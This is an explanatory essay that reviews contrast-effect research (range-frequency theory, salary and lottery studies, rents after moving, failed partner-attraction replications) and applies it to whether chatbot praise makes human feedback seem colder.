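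*Memory and Sampling in Contextual Judgment* (Tripp, 2013) describes a 1965 experiment in which Parducci had people rate squares of nine sizes. Some people saw mostly medium-sized squares, and others saw mostly very small and very large ones. The two groups rated the squares differently. Neither the mean nor the range could explain this, because both sets averaged 14 cm and ran from 5.4 cm to 23.2 cm, but a square of a given size could rank higher in one set than in the other. Giving equal weight to a square's position in the range and its rank produced predictions that closely matched the ratings.

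A gambling experiment from 1968 relates the theory more closely to happiness. In each round, participants turned over one of three cards, won the amount on it, and rated how satisfied they were. Some won between 1 and 21 cents, with the larger amounts coming up more often. Others won between 7 and 27 cents, with the smaller amounts coming up more often. Both groups won an average of 14 cents a round. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7, the group that usually won near the top of its range averaged 4.5, and the other group averaged 3.4. Range-frequency theory with w = 0.5 predicted 4.5 and 3.5. Adaptation-level theory predicts no difference, but none of the 30 people in the less satisfied group had an average as high as 4.5.

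Parducci lists ten such comparisons from published experiments on money, squares, dots, sweetness, numbers and faces. In all ten, people gave higher ratings on average to the set with mostly high items, but they rated an item from the middle of the range lower in that set than in the other. The colleague's remark corresponds to that middle item. Parducci and his collaborators ran most of these experiments, and he chose the comparisons from the data he had, so the ten results probably overstate the support for the theory somewhat.

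Smith, Diener and Wedell tested the theory in 1989 on outcomes that matter more to people than a few cents. They showed 158 students sets of test scores or tips from waiting at events, described either as the student's own or as those of a group of similar students. The students rated how satisfied they would be with particular results on a scale from 1 to 11. When the results were their own, the ratings averaged 5.88 for a set with mostly low results and a few high ones, and 6.41 for a set with the same mean but mostly high results. The mostly high set also rated higher when students judged each set as a whole, at 6.72 against 6.13. A given score, however, was more satisfying when most of the other scores were low.

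The students gave rank a weight of 0.71 when the results were their own and 0.47 when they were a group's. Smith and colleagues hadn't expected this difference and call their explanations speculative. Remarks addressed to the user resemble her own results. With a weight of 0.71, her average for the ten remarks would be 0.53 instead of 0.56, while her average for the remarks from people would be 0.24, almost the same as before. Giving rank more weight therefore reduces her overall gain from the chatbot's praise, but her loss with people remains.

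The students only imagined their scores and tips. The card players did win their money, and the two experiments had consistent results, but neither lasted longer than a laboratory session. They show how people judge items within a set they have just seen, but they can't show whether months of praise build up such a set.

### Six theories and a list of salaries

In 2006, Stewart, Chater and Brown proposed decision by sampling, a theory in which only rank matters. They suggested that people draw a sample of comparable items from memory and compare the new item with each of them. People can tell which of two items is better but not by how much, so their judgement depends only on the proportion of the sample that is worse than the new item. If the user's sample contained all ten remarks, the colleague's 5 would fall from 0.75 to 0.33.

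Range-frequency theory and decision by sampling predict different results if a developer tones a chatbot down. Suppose all five of its remarks were 7s instead of 8s and 9s. They would still outrank everything people said, so under decision by sampling the colleague's remark would stay at 0.33. Under range-frequency theory it would recover from 0.38 to 0.47, because the top of the range would fall from 9 to 7.

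Birnbaum and Rouvere compared these two theories and four others using salaries. Participants imagined finding a list of what people with the same job and ability earned, then rated from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each salary. The experiments tested whether rank matters when the mean can't explain the result, and whether the endpoints matter when rank stays the same.

The experiment on rank used two lists of 22 salaries from $40,000 to $52,000, bunched in different places so that $46,000 ranked ninth from the bottom on one list and fourteenth on the other. The list on which it ranked higher also had the higher mean, about $46,400 compared with $45,700. A theory based on the mean therefore predicts that $46,000 should look no better on that list, while a theory based on rank predicts that it should look better. People rated it higher where it ranked higher, by roughly a third of a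 standard deviation. When Birnbaum and Rouvere plotted the ratings for the two lists against salary, the curves crossed twice, near $44,000 and $48,000, as the rank theory predicts.

In their experiment on endpoints, Birnbaum and Rouvere kept 13 salaries at the same ranks on four lists and changed the extremes. The lowest salary was either $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was either $52,000 or $70,000. People rated the 13 salaries highest when both extremes were low and lowest when both were high. Under the original form of decision by sampling, the ratings should have been the same on all four lists. A higher top salary lowered the ratings of the whole list, including salaries well below the mean.

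| Theory | What the judgement depends on | Explains the effect of rank? | Explains the effect of endpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation level | Distance from the mean | No | No |
| Correlation–regression | Distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations | No | Broadly |
| Inferred distribution | Rank in a bell curve that people infer from the mean and endpoints | No | Broadly |
| Ensemble | Distance from the mean, relative to the endpoint on the same side | No | Partly |
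| Decision by sampling | Rank alone | Yes | No |
| Range-frequency | Position in the range, and rank | Yes | Yes |

Only range-frequency theory fits both experiments, but decision by sampling may be fixable. Tripp combined it with a model of how easily people tell remembered items apart, and the combined model matched range-frequency theory's fit to earlier data, including effects of the range.

About a third of the participants in the experiment on rank (104 of 325) gave unusual answers, such as the same rating for every salary, and Birnbaum and Rouvere left them out of the main comparison. Of these, 64 came from one group and 40 from the other, which could have undone some of the balance that random assignment provides. The experiment on endpoints lost a smaller share, 107 of 607, and its results also matched the theory's predictions.

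The effects were also weaker than the simple formula predicts. Average ratings in the experiment on rank ran from 1.6 to 5.6 instead of from 1 to 7, and changing the endpoints moved the ratings less than predicted. Birnbaum and Rouvere suggest that people also compared the salaries with others they knew about and saved the extreme ratings for those. The same presumably applies to praise, so the fall from 0.75 to 0.38 in the worked example is probably an overestimate, even if the theory is right.

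### What the formulas leave open

The formulas turn a comparison set into a judgement, but they don't specify what belongs in the set. The worked example assumed that it was the ten remarks. In practice, the set can depend on the item being judged. Birnbaum has shown that when one group of people rates how big the number 9 is and another group rates 221, the 9 can get the higher rating, presumably because it brings small numbers to mind. A colleague's remark might likewise bring to mind only what colleagues have said. Separate evidence is needed to show whether chatbot remarks ever join that set.

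People also judge a set of items against their past experience. Among full-time workers in the salary study, those who earned more gave the same salaries lower ratings. Birnbaum and Rouvere used the theory to estimate, from these ratings, the salary range each group seemed to have in mind. It ran from about $27,000 to $58,000 for the lowest earners and from about $39,000 to $69,000 for the highest, though these endpoints depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Some participants gave every salary a 1 and commented that nobody could live on so little. For them, what they already knew outweighed the list of 22 salaries. Years of remarks from other people might outweigh a few weeks of chatbot praise in the same way.

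Imagined items can count too. The students in the 1989 experiment behaved as if their own possible results ranged beyond those they had seen. Someone who has read novels and watched films already knows what lavish praise sounds like. If her range ran from 0 to 10 before she used a chatbot, the chatbot could change only the rank of the colleague's remark. With w = 0.5, her rating of the remark would fall from 0.63 to 0.42, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.37.

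The example also assumes that warmer is always better. In one of Parducci's experiments, people judged photographs of an actress showing different degrees of friendliness, as if meeting her for the first time, and found a moderately friendly face the most pleasant. If the chatbot's 9 sounds gushing to the user, she may rank it below a sincere 6, and then it would make the colleague look better.

Tripp points out that these theories rely on memory without specifying how it works, and so they don't settle how quickly old remarks fade. Frederick and Loewenstein's version of the adaptation level has a term for this. After each remark, the new level is

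new AL = a × latest remark + (1 − a) × old AL

where a is the speed of adaptation. At a = 0 the level never moves, and at a = 1 it is simply the last thing she heard. Suppose it starts at 4 and a is 0.1. The chatbot's first three remarks lift it to 5.2, already above the colleague's 5, and all five lift it to 5.9. But if she then hears only ordinary remarks of 4 from people, seven of them bring it back below 5. A shift that comes and goes so quickly might not last the working day.

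If instead nothing fades and every remark counts equally, a user who has heard 1,000 remarks from people, averaging 4, would need about 280 from the chatbot before a 5 fell below neutral. Lowering the neutral point by much would then take hundreds more remarks from people. Depending on how memory works, the same theory therefore allows a shift that happens within minutes and fades within hours, or one that takes months to build up and is very hard to reverse. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities in laboratory sessions, because participants have little time to forget.

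A lower rating could also mean only that the user has changed how she uses the rating scale. In *Hedonic Treadmill*, Frederick (2007) imagines someone who moves to a flat with a sea view and still enjoys it, but rates it no higher than her old view of a car park because she now expects more of a "great" view. He calls this a satisfaction treadmill. Range-frequency theory could fit a drop from 5.5 to 3.3 in the user's rating of her colleague's remark equally well whether or not the remark had started to hurt.

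## Whether chatbots and people are judged on the same scale

The ten-remark example put the chatbot's praise and people's praise into one comparison set, which lowered the colleague's "good, but fix section two" from 0.75 to 0.38. If the user keeps a separate set for chatbots, the colleague's remark is compared only with what other people have said, and it stays at 0.75 however lavish the chatbot's praise is.

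### Comparison sets that stay apart

The psychologist D. R. Brown showed in *Stimulus-Similarity and the Anchoring of Subjective Scales* (1953) that people compare a thing with only some of what they have just experienced. His participants judged how heavy a series of weights felt. Lifting an extra, much heavier weight between judgements made the others feel lighter. Moving a heavy tray out of the way had much less effect, apparently because participants didn't think of the tray as one of the weights.

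How much people like something also depends on how they categorize it. In *Protection for the good*, Zellner, Kern and Parker asked people how much they liked gourmet and ordinary coffee. Very good coffee tends to make ordinary coffee seem worse, but this effect was substantially smaller among people who regarded the two as different kinds of drink. Those people chose their own categories, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. But the effect also shrinks when experimenters tell participants that the drinks or birds they are comparing belong to different groups. Similarly, users who think of chatbot praise as something software produces may be less likely to find human praise disappointing by comparison.

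Experience can teach people to put things in separate categories. Rota and Zellner, in *The categorization effect in hedonic contrast*, point out that experts treat as separate kinds what novices see as varieties of one thing. Attractive orchids made plainer orchids look worse to both experts and novices, but experts were less prone to this contrast between categories that novices didn't recognise. If the same goes for chatbots, long use could weaken their effect on how users judge colleagues. Someone who has used chatbots for years may see their enthusiasm as typical of chatbots and stop expecting it from people, while a newcomer doesn't yet make that distinction.

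Separation can also be partial. In their 2023 salary research, Birnbaum and Rouvere assumed that participants merged the list they saw and everything they already knew about pay into a single context. They later had each participant judge salaries against several lists, each showing what others earned for the same work. In *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects* (2025), they found that the judgements were mostly a compromise between two range-frequency values, one based on the list in front of the participant and the other on the salaries from all the trials.

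This compromise correctly predicted when people would be happier with a lower salary than with a higher one, which can happen when the lower salary ranks high in the list it appears in. Praise may work similarly. "Not bad" from an editor who never compliments anyone can please a writer more than "wonderful" from one who says it to everybody.

For the colleague's remark, the list in front of the user would be what people at the office say, and the wider context would include the chatbot. Suppose v is the weight she gives to the office. Her judgement is then

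J = v × 0.75 + (1 − v) × 0.38

If v is 0.8, the remark falls from 0.75 to 0.68, and if v is 0.5, it falls to 0.57. These weights are invented. The real weight on the office could well be higher than the weight for salaries, because Birnbaum and Rouvere's lists all contained the same kind of thing, and a chatbot and a colleague have less in common than two sets of salaries.

One of their results didn't fit range-frequency theory, in which the top of a list makes no difference to the lowest item. People who earned the least at a firm became less satisfied as the firm's highest salary rose, which Birnbaum and Rouvere attribute to unfairness. A chatbot's compliments seem unlikely to cause the same resentment, because they go to the user herself and nobody else is getting what she feels she deserves. The result therefore may not mean that a chatbot could make even the coldest remark sting more.

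### Reading a friend's message after a chatbot's

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about her bad day and gets three sympathetic paragraphs. Then a friend texts, "Ugh, sorry. Drinks Friday?" Bless and Schwarz's inclusion/exclusion model helps predict how the friend's message will sound to her.

This is the theory behind the example of Nixon and Gingrich, in which the same information produced assimilation when people included it in their picture of the thing being judged, and contrast when they used it in the standard. How people use the information depends on why they think it came to mind, whether it describes the thing being judged, and whether it would be appropriate to mention in the conversation.

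Experiments in which people learn some words and then read about a stranger show why the apparent reason matters. In 1993, Strack and colleagues reminded some participants of the words before they judged the stranger. These participants judged the stranger in the opposite direction from the words, while the others judged the stranger in line with them. One explanation is that the reminded participants tried to remove the words' influence and removed too much, including some of their own reaction to the stranger.

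With kindness fresh in her mind, the user may take "Drinks Friday?" as a sign of real concern. If she suspects that the chatbot has made her sentimental, she may overcorrect and find the text colder than she otherwise would. Bless and Schwarz think such corrections are less likely in ordinary conversation than in the laboratory, because people expect earlier remarks to bear on later ones and so don't see their influence as something to correct.

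The chatbot's paragraphs also can't be part of her picture of the text, since her friend didn't write them. They remain easy to recall, though, and may become the standard she compares the text with, making it sound curt. Overcorrection changes her view of this one message, whereas a higher standard lowers her opinion of every message she compares with it, including those from her mother and her colleague. The idea that chatbots change what feels ordinary requires a higher standard, and an experiment that used only one message from one friend couldn't distinguish that from overcorrection.

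The conversational rule that people avoid telling the same listener the same thing twice matters mostly for researchers. If researchers ask about support from a chatbot and then about support in general, a participant may leave the chatbot out of her second answer because she has already covered it. She would then report less support in general, and it would look as though the chatbot had made everyone else seem less supportive.

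### When a boundary produces contrast

How people group things can reverse the effect those things have on their judgments. Students in their first month at university recalled a good or bad event from the past two years. Recalling a good event made them more satisfied with their current lives. When the instructions specified an event from before university, recalling a good one made them less satisfied. The added instruction led them to compare their present lives with that earlier period instead of treating it as part of the present.

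In this example a boundary creates contrast, whereas with the coffees it reduced contrast. The two findings are compatible, because people naturally compare university with school, while somebody who regards gourmet coffee as a different drink has little reason to compare it with ordinary coffee. Contrast therefore seems to require two things distinct enough not to blend together but similar enough to be worth comparing. A chatbot's sympathy and a friend's sympathy about the same bad day plausibly meet both conditions, but a chatbot's compliment on code and a friend's sympathy probably don't.

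Categories are also easy to change. In one experiment that Bless and Schwarz describe, participants rated a bottle of wine shown alongside lobster, cigarettes and a TV guide. Some had first been asked which items were food, which grouped the wine with the lobster. Others had been asked which items a shop must sell quickly, which grouped it with the cigarettes. Participants rated the wine higher when it was grouped with the lobster. A user can likewise group a chatbot with her other software or with the people she turns to when she is upset. Companion apps encourage the second grouping, and so does a survey that asks her to rank her friends, family and chatbot as sources of support. Such a survey might create the comparison it was meant to detect.

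The size of a contrast effect depends on the other examples in the standard. Adding one scandal-ridden politician to a standard improves the ratings of other politicians less when the standard already contains many honest ones. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's sympathy should shift the standard less for a user who can easily recall a dozen kind messages from people than for one who can recall two.

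### Evidence that people move towards the AI

The clearest findings from actual conversations concern assimilation. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people hold three conversations of about five minutes each with a chatbot based on GPT-4, while another 193 wrote journal entries instead. The topics ranged from gratitude to guilt and depression, and everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation or entry. A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the emotional tone of the writing from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

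The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. Its tone also followed the user's, roughly according to

chatbot's tone = 3.9 + 0.59 × user's tone

A user whose tone was a 2 would therefore get a reply of about 5.1, which is 3.1 points higher, while a user whose tone was an 8 would get about 8.6, which is 0.6 points higher. This evidence suggests that the chatbot's tone is furthest above users' own when they bring it their troubles, which is also when they are likely to turn to a friend.

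On negative topics, users' tone became more positive over the conversation. Heffner and colleagues conclude that users gradually adopted the chatbot's positivity. But some of the rise may have occurred because the instructions asked people to begin with, for example, a time when they had felt very low, which left little room to become more negative. On positive topics, users' tone became slightly less positive even though the chatbot's stayed high, which fits a drift back from an extreme start better than it fits imitation. The journal writers wrote only one entry on each topic, so comparing users with them can't settle the matter.

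Imitation probably explains part of it. The tone of the chatbot's last message helped predict the tone of the user's next one, even after allowing for the tone of the user's previous message. On negative topics, the chatbot's tone accounted for 68.6% of the variation that the two predictors explained together, compared with 46.1% on positive topics.

People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, with the largest differences on negative ones. To explain this, Heffner and colleagues adapted a model from research on gambling tasks, in which happiness depends on whether outcomes are better or worse than expected. Their version treats the tone of each message a user writes as the outcome:

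happiness ~ 2.20 × E₁ + 0.55 × E₂ + 0.97 × E₃

E₁ is the tone of the user's first message minus 5, the neutral point of the scale. E₂ is the average tone of the middle messages minus the tone of the first, and E₃ is the tone of the last message minus the tone of the first. The evidence for the weight on E₂ is weak. Suppose a user starts at 2, averages 4 in the middle and finishes at 6. Then E₁, E₂ and E₃ are −3, 2 and 4, and the weighted total is about −1.6. If she had stopped after her first message, as a journal writer does, the total would have been −6.6.

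Heffner and colleagues call these differences "sentiment prediction errors", but their model contains only the users' own messages, so it doesn't show that the chatbot's warmth surprised them. It shows that people tend to feel better when they end a conversation more positively than they began it, but not that they came to expect the chatbot's tone from anybody. Heffner and colleagues suggest that the reference point might move during longer conversations. If it moved towards the chatbot's tone and stayed there, a friend's ordinary message would disappoint users, but the participants didn't judge a message from a friend afterwards.

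In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot had participants judge people by asking whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on the whole. An AI system trained on slightly biased human answers had exaggerated the bias and leaned heavily towards "sad". Participants who saw its answers gradually came to see more sadness themselves.

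This shows that an AI system can change how people read human emotion. However, participants were shown the system's assessment of the same faces they were judging, so they had a reason to follow it. The user would be in a similar position if she pasted in her colleague's remark, asked what he meant by it, and was told that he sounded dismissive. He would then seem colder to her even if her neutral point hadn't moved.

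Assimilation can lower people's regard for one another. Kim and McGill, in *AI-Induced Dehumanization* (2024), found that when AI agents appeared to have humanlike social and emotional abilities, participants then saw actual people as less human and treated them worse. Kim and McGill attribute this to the two categories moving closer together, so that the machine seems more human and people seem less so. When the AI's abilities clearly exceeded any human's, the effect was contrast, and participants saw people as more human.

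After months with a warm chatbot, a user might therefore think less of her colleague's kindness without comparing him with it. If kind words now seem to her like something any program can produce, his "good" may sound less sincere but just as warm. Researchers who measured only how much she valued his remark would mistake this for a higher standard of warmth.

### What the AI label changes

People respond differently to the same words when they think a machine wrote them. Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written replies created more closeness than human-written ones in emotional exchanges, but only when the AI's replies were labeled as human-written. This could mean that people keep AI in a category of its own, or that they judge AI and people on the same scale and mark the AI down.

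Discounting the chatbot's remarks protects the colleague only in part. Suppose the user takes three points off each of the chatbot's five remarks, so that the 8s count as 5s and the 9s as 6s, but still judges them in the same set as the human remarks. The range runs from 2 to 6, as it did before she used a chatbot, but more of the remarks now score 5 or 6. The range-frequency value of the colleague's 5 is therefore 0.60, compared with 0.75 if the chatbot's remarks don't count and 0.38 if they count in full. Evidence that people value AI empathy less doesn't establish that they judge it separately from human empathy.

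There are signs that chatbots have some influence on their users, such as the small drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found with an affirming chatbot. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) found in *How Human Is AI?* that the way users talk to a chatbot can also affect how they talk to people. The researchers recruited Americans who supervise others at work and randomly assigned them to praise ChatGPT for its answers, blame it, express anger at it, or stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted to forgetting a critical test before a product launch.

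Participants wrote emails with more negative emotion after blaming ChatGPT than after praising it (average scores of 2.21 and 1.38), and with more hostility (2.08 and 1.21). If the groups were of similar size, the difference in negative emotion is about 0.7 standard deviations. That is fairly large, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 151 emails across four groups. To check that participants wrote the emails themselves, the researchers included a hidden instruction, in white text, to use the word "oblivious". They discarded the 19 emails that contained it, since their writers had presumably pasted the task into an AI system.

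Bernays and colleagues report differences between blame and praise, so it isn't clear whether blaming ChatGPT made people harsher or praising it made them gentler. The participants had also just been instructed to use a particular tone with ChatGPT, and telling it that it should be ashamed of its work is practice for reprimanding Jamie. The researchers did not vary how warmly ChatGPT spoke or ask participants how other people's words sounded to them. The experiment does show that a manner adopted with a chatbot can carry over to a person within the same session. If that extends to kindness, a user who picks up a chatbot's warmth may write more warmly to her colleague, who may then reply more warmly to her.

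## Contrast effects in everyday life and how well they replicate

Most of the contrast effects described so far were found in laboratory sessions where people judged things like squares, salaries and coffee. A chatbot could make a colleague sound cold only if contrast also changes how people feel about someone they know, and lasts at least until the next morning. The closest research is on romantic partners, lottery winners and people who have moved to a new city. Contrast seems to be real in some of these cases, but the best-known result about partners failed to replicate.

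### Strangers and partners

Slate's *A new twist in the debate over pornography's role in romantic relationships* (2016) describes a study in which the psychologist Douglas Kenrick asked male students at Montana State University to rate a photograph of an average-looking woman. Men who had just watched *Charlie's Angels*, a television series about three glamorous detectives, found her less attractive than men who hadn't. Kenrick and Sara Gutierres published the result in 1980. The viewers had chosen the programme themselves and may already have been pickier, but two laboratory experiments in the same paper gave similar results.

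Later work on strangers' faces mostly agrees. In *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness*, Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman report that people who saw faces one at a time rated the same face higher when most of the others were less attractive. Ratings depended on both the range of attractiveness in the set and each face's rank within it, as range-frequency theory predicts. But in *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces*, people rated an average face higher when it was displayed between two attractive ones, which is assimilation. Timing might matter for praise too. A user who reads a chatbot's comments and her colleague's side by side could react differently from a user who gets them a day apart.

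Contrast also affects consequential decisions about strangers. In a speed-dating study by Bhargava and Fisman, cited by Jost (2020) in *Persistence of commuting habits*, people were less likely to want a date with someone if they had just met somebody attractive.

In 1989 Kenrick, Gutierres and Laurie Goldberg tested the idea on how people felt about their own partners. They told participants that the study was about judgements of controversial art. According to *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships* (Lehmiller, 2016), each participant saw either 16 nude centrefolds of the opposite sex or 16 pieces of abstract art, then answered questions about their partner. Men who had seen the centrefolds reported less attraction to their partners and less love for them, but women showed no such effect.

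If that result were reliable, it would strongly support the chatbot hypothesis, because a few minutes of looking at idealised strangers would have changed how men felt about someone they loved. Rhonda Balzarini, Kiersten Dobson, Kristi Chin and Lorne Campbell repeated the experiment three times, with at least 120 men and 90 women each time, and published the results in 2017. Kenrick advised them, suggested more recent centrefolds, and later reviewed their paper. None of the experiments found the effect in men or women.

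The original study had only 30 men. If half of them saw the centrefolds, the two groups had to differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation for the result to be significant. An experiment that small can detect only a large effect, or a small one that chance has inflated. The replications make a large effect very unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Even with the men from all three pooled, about 360 people, a true effect of d = 0.20 would have been significant only about half the time. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop of that size in social satisfaction with an affirming chatbot.

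Kenrick offered Slate several other explanations. The online participants may have paid less attention than students in a laboratory, or felt uncomfortable looking at nudes in a café. Or the effect may have faded because pornography is now everywhere: "Maybe the damage has been done." Balzarini raised the same possibility in an interview for Dolan (2017), *Study: Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners*. She added that if the effect depends on details such as being in a laboratory, it may not be robust enough to matter in real relationships.

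The idea that the damage has been done fits range-frequency theory, because 16 more pictures hardly change a comparison set that already contains thousands. It is also hard to test, because a null result can be explained by saying that the effect had already happened to everyone. Chatbot trials have the same problem, since three more weeks may have little effect on people in the neutral group who have already spent a year with an affirming chatbot at home.

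A newer experiment, reported in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025), did find a contrast effect. Men who watched a sexually explicit film rated their partners less favourably than men who watched something non-sexual. A film may have a stronger effect than still pictures. But three replications failed, and this positive result came from a different procedure, so it would be unwise to rely on a contrast effect in how people rate their partners.

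Surveys cover longer exposure but have trouble identifying the cause. The sociologist Sam Perry analyzed data on more than 1,000 Americans who were interviewed in 2006 and again in 2012. People who used more pornography in 2006 tended to be less happy with their marriages six years later, even among those whose marriages had started out equally good. As Slate points out, shame or quarrels about pornography could produce this result without any contrast effect. Similarly, if a wife who spends hours with a chatbot comes to find her husband cold, he may really have become colder because he resents those hours.

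Contrast effects are easier to find when people judge strangers, perhaps because they have only a photograph to go on rather than years of memories, as with a partner. If that is the reason, a chatbot should affect how a user sees her new manager more than how she sees an old friend.

### Lottery winners

In *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of major lottery prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. They expected the thrill of winning to make ordinary pleasures seem dull by contrast, and they expected winners to get used to the new pleasures their money bought.

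The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and they took less pleasure in everyday events, rating them 3.33 on average compared with 3.82 on a scale from 0 to 5. The events included talking with a friend and getting a compliment, so this is one of the few studies of how much people enjoy ordinary kindness after something far more exciting.

The evidence is weak, however, because nobody interviewed the winners before they won. They may never have enjoyed breakfast or compliments as much as the comparison group did. A second study in the paper found no such difference between people who buy lottery tickets and people who don't, which makes this less likely but can't replace a measurement from before the win. Winning also changes daily life in other ways that could explain the difference. For example, winners may enjoy talking with a friend less after the friend has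 asked them for a loan.

A survey of Swedish lottery players that Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published in 2020 had a much better design. They contacted players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and compared winners of large prizes with players who had had the same chance of winning, so the prizes were in effect randomly assigned. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain lasted for more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* lists the questions, which included how happy people were, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they were with their finances, their homes, and their friends and family. Satisfaction with finances seemed to account for much of the lasting gain.

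This is further evidence against the strong form of the hedonic treadmill. It doesn't contradict the 1978 result about small pleasures, because the Swedish survey didn't measure how much people enjoyed compliments. In the example with ten remarks, the user's average pleasure in feedback rose while her pleasure in people's remarks fell. Lottery winners could have had the same mixture of gains and losses, though the evidence for the losses is weaker because it comes from 22 people, while the evidence for the gains is good.

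### What happens after a move

People who move between cities provide better evidence on how long a reference point lasts. *New Yorkers Commute More Everywhere* (Simonsohn, 2006) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families for decades. People who moved from a city with long commutes chose longer commutes in their new city than people from a city with short ones. When they moved again within the new city, they revised their commutes in the opposite direction. Simonsohn and George Loewenstein found the same pattern in rents that year. Someone who moves from San Francisco to Pittsburgh tends to rent a more expensive flat than a comparable local, presumably because Pittsburgh rents look cheap after San Francisco.

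Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Memory and Reference Prices*, repeated the housing study with about three times as much data, from 1983 to 2013, and got a similar result. They compared otherwise identical households that moved to the same city from places whose typical rents differed by one standard deviation. The household from the more expensive place paid 3.4% more, or $34 a month on a rent of $1,000. The effect is small, but a difference in how people use words can't explain it, because it was measured in the rent households paid.

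Jost found the commuting effect in Germany, using employment records for 6% of workers covered by social security. In Munich, where the average commute was 17.5 minutes, people who had moved from areas averaging 11 minutes commuted 30% less than the city average, and those from areas averaging over 23 minutes commuted 35% more. These raw figures may partly reflect differences in wages or jobs, which Jost's main analysis allowed for. The effect appeared only in people who moved to urban areas, and it was not significant for moves between larger labour market regions. It was stronger among older employees, who had presumably spent longer getting used to commutes in their old region.

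Rents in the old city seem to influence a household's first choice of home in the new city but not its second. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, rents in the city of origin no longer mattered when a household moved again within the new city, although the sample was too small to show that the effects on the two choices really differed. This leaves a wide range of possible durations, because moving is expensive and people may stay in a flat for years after it has stopped looking cheap. Their sense of what is cheap might have shifted back within a few weeks.

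A newcomer might also overpay because she doesn't yet know what local flats cost. The old city would then have affected her forecast of local prices rather than her standard for what counts as cheap. Under either explanation, her mistake would disappear by the second move. Bordalo and colleagues argue that a mover who looks up rents online learns more about local prices but still remembers the old ones. That is plausible, but they didn't measure what the movers knew.

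Their theory is useful for the chatbot case because it specifies how memory works, which Helson's and Parducci's theories do not. They propose that a price calls to mind past prices, especially similar ones, and that the average of what a person recalls becomes the norm. For someone who has known two levels, the old one and the current one,

norm = old + w × (current − old)

w = πS(0) / (πS(0) + (1 − π)S(d))

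Here π is the share of her experience that was at the current level, d is the distance between the two levels, and S is how easily a memory comes to mind given its distance from the current level. S is largest at zero, so memories that match the present come to mind most easily.

Suppose half the user's remembered remarks are chatbot praise at 8.6 and half are human remarks at 5, like the colleague's. If all of them came to mind equally easily, her norm would be 6.8, and the colleague's remark would be 1.8 below it. But if a human remark brings other human remarks to mind four times as easily as it does the chatbot's, w is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 0.8. Her norm is then about 5.7 and the colleague's remark is 0.7 below it, so the chatbot still makes him seem colder, but much less so.

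The theory also implies that people should readjust faster to conditions they have experienced before. Among households that had moved twice between cities, the rent in the city they had just left mattered less if they had previously lived somewhere with rents like those in the new city, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, someone who worked among reserved colleagues for twenty years before chatbots existed should readjust to such colleagues faster than a teenager who has had little feedback from anyone.

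Almost all of the effect came from people who moved to cheaper cities. Bordalo and colleagues explain this by a principle from research on the senses, that a given difference is easier to notice when the level is low. If the same principle applied to praise, the coldest remarks would suffer most from comparison with a chatbot. Range-frequency theory predicted the reverse for the ten remarks, with the user's warmest friends losing the most. The housing evidence for the asymmetry isn't solid enough to settle this, because Simonsohn and Loewenstein looked for the asymmetry in their smaller sample and didn't find it.

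Someone who has moved from San Francisco to Pittsburgh forms new memories only of Pittsburgh. A chatbot user who returns to it every evening keeps adding memories both of the chatbot and of life without it, as if she still worked in San Francisco for half of each week. The readjustment in these studies therefore suggests what might happen after she gives up the chatbot, but it may never be complete while she is still using it.

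### Contrast that people expect but don't feel

People believe in contrast effects even where there are none. Novemsky and Ratner (2003), in *The Time Course and Impact of Consumers' Erroneous Beliefs about Hedonic Contrast*, ran four experiments on how much people enjoy an experience that follows a worse one. Participants expected the worse experience to make the next one more enjoyable, but it didn't. After a short delay, they correctly remembered feeling no contrast. After a long delay, they recalled a contrast that they hadn't felt. This false memory disappeared when people concentrated on how much they had enjoyed the experience at the time.

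This makes it harder to trust users' accounts of what chatbots have done to them. The teenager who wrote that a chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet her expectations may be right. But she may also assume that friends must seem dull after an attentive chatbot, and remember her conversations with them as duller than they were. This error becomes more likely the more often people read that chatbots make human company disappointing. A user is less likely to make it if she rates a conversation with a friend right afterward than if she waits until the end of the month.

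### Mild criticism and mild praise

Contrast may also affect criticism more than praise. In eight experiments with 4,999 people, reported in Voichek and Novemsky's *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast*, comparisons changed how bad people felt about losses more than how good they felt about gains.

In one experiment, participants received 40 cents and had to bet it on a coin flip, which either doubled the money or lost it. Beforehand, some were told that the most anyone could receive was 50 cents, and others that it was $5. They then rated how painful or pleasurable the result was, from 1 to 7.

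| | Most anyone could receive: 50 cents | Most anyone could receive: $5 | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain of losing 40 cents | 3.93 | 2.77 | 0.62 |
| Pleasure of winning 40 cents | 6.09 | 5.91 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Losing 40 cents hurt much less when other people might be losing $5, but winning 40 cents was about as pleasant either way. The winners' ratings were close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden some contrast but can't fully explain the difference, because the same pattern appeared in an experiment where ratings of gains were near the middle. In that experiment, people imagined carrying either $10 or $50 and then gaining or losing $8. The expected impact of the loss was about 54 on a 100-point scale with $10 and 35 with $50, while that of the gain was 49 and 47. In another experiment, about saving or losing ten minutes on a commute, contrast affected both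 outcomes, but the effect was larger for lost time (d = 1.10) than for saved time (d = 0.44).

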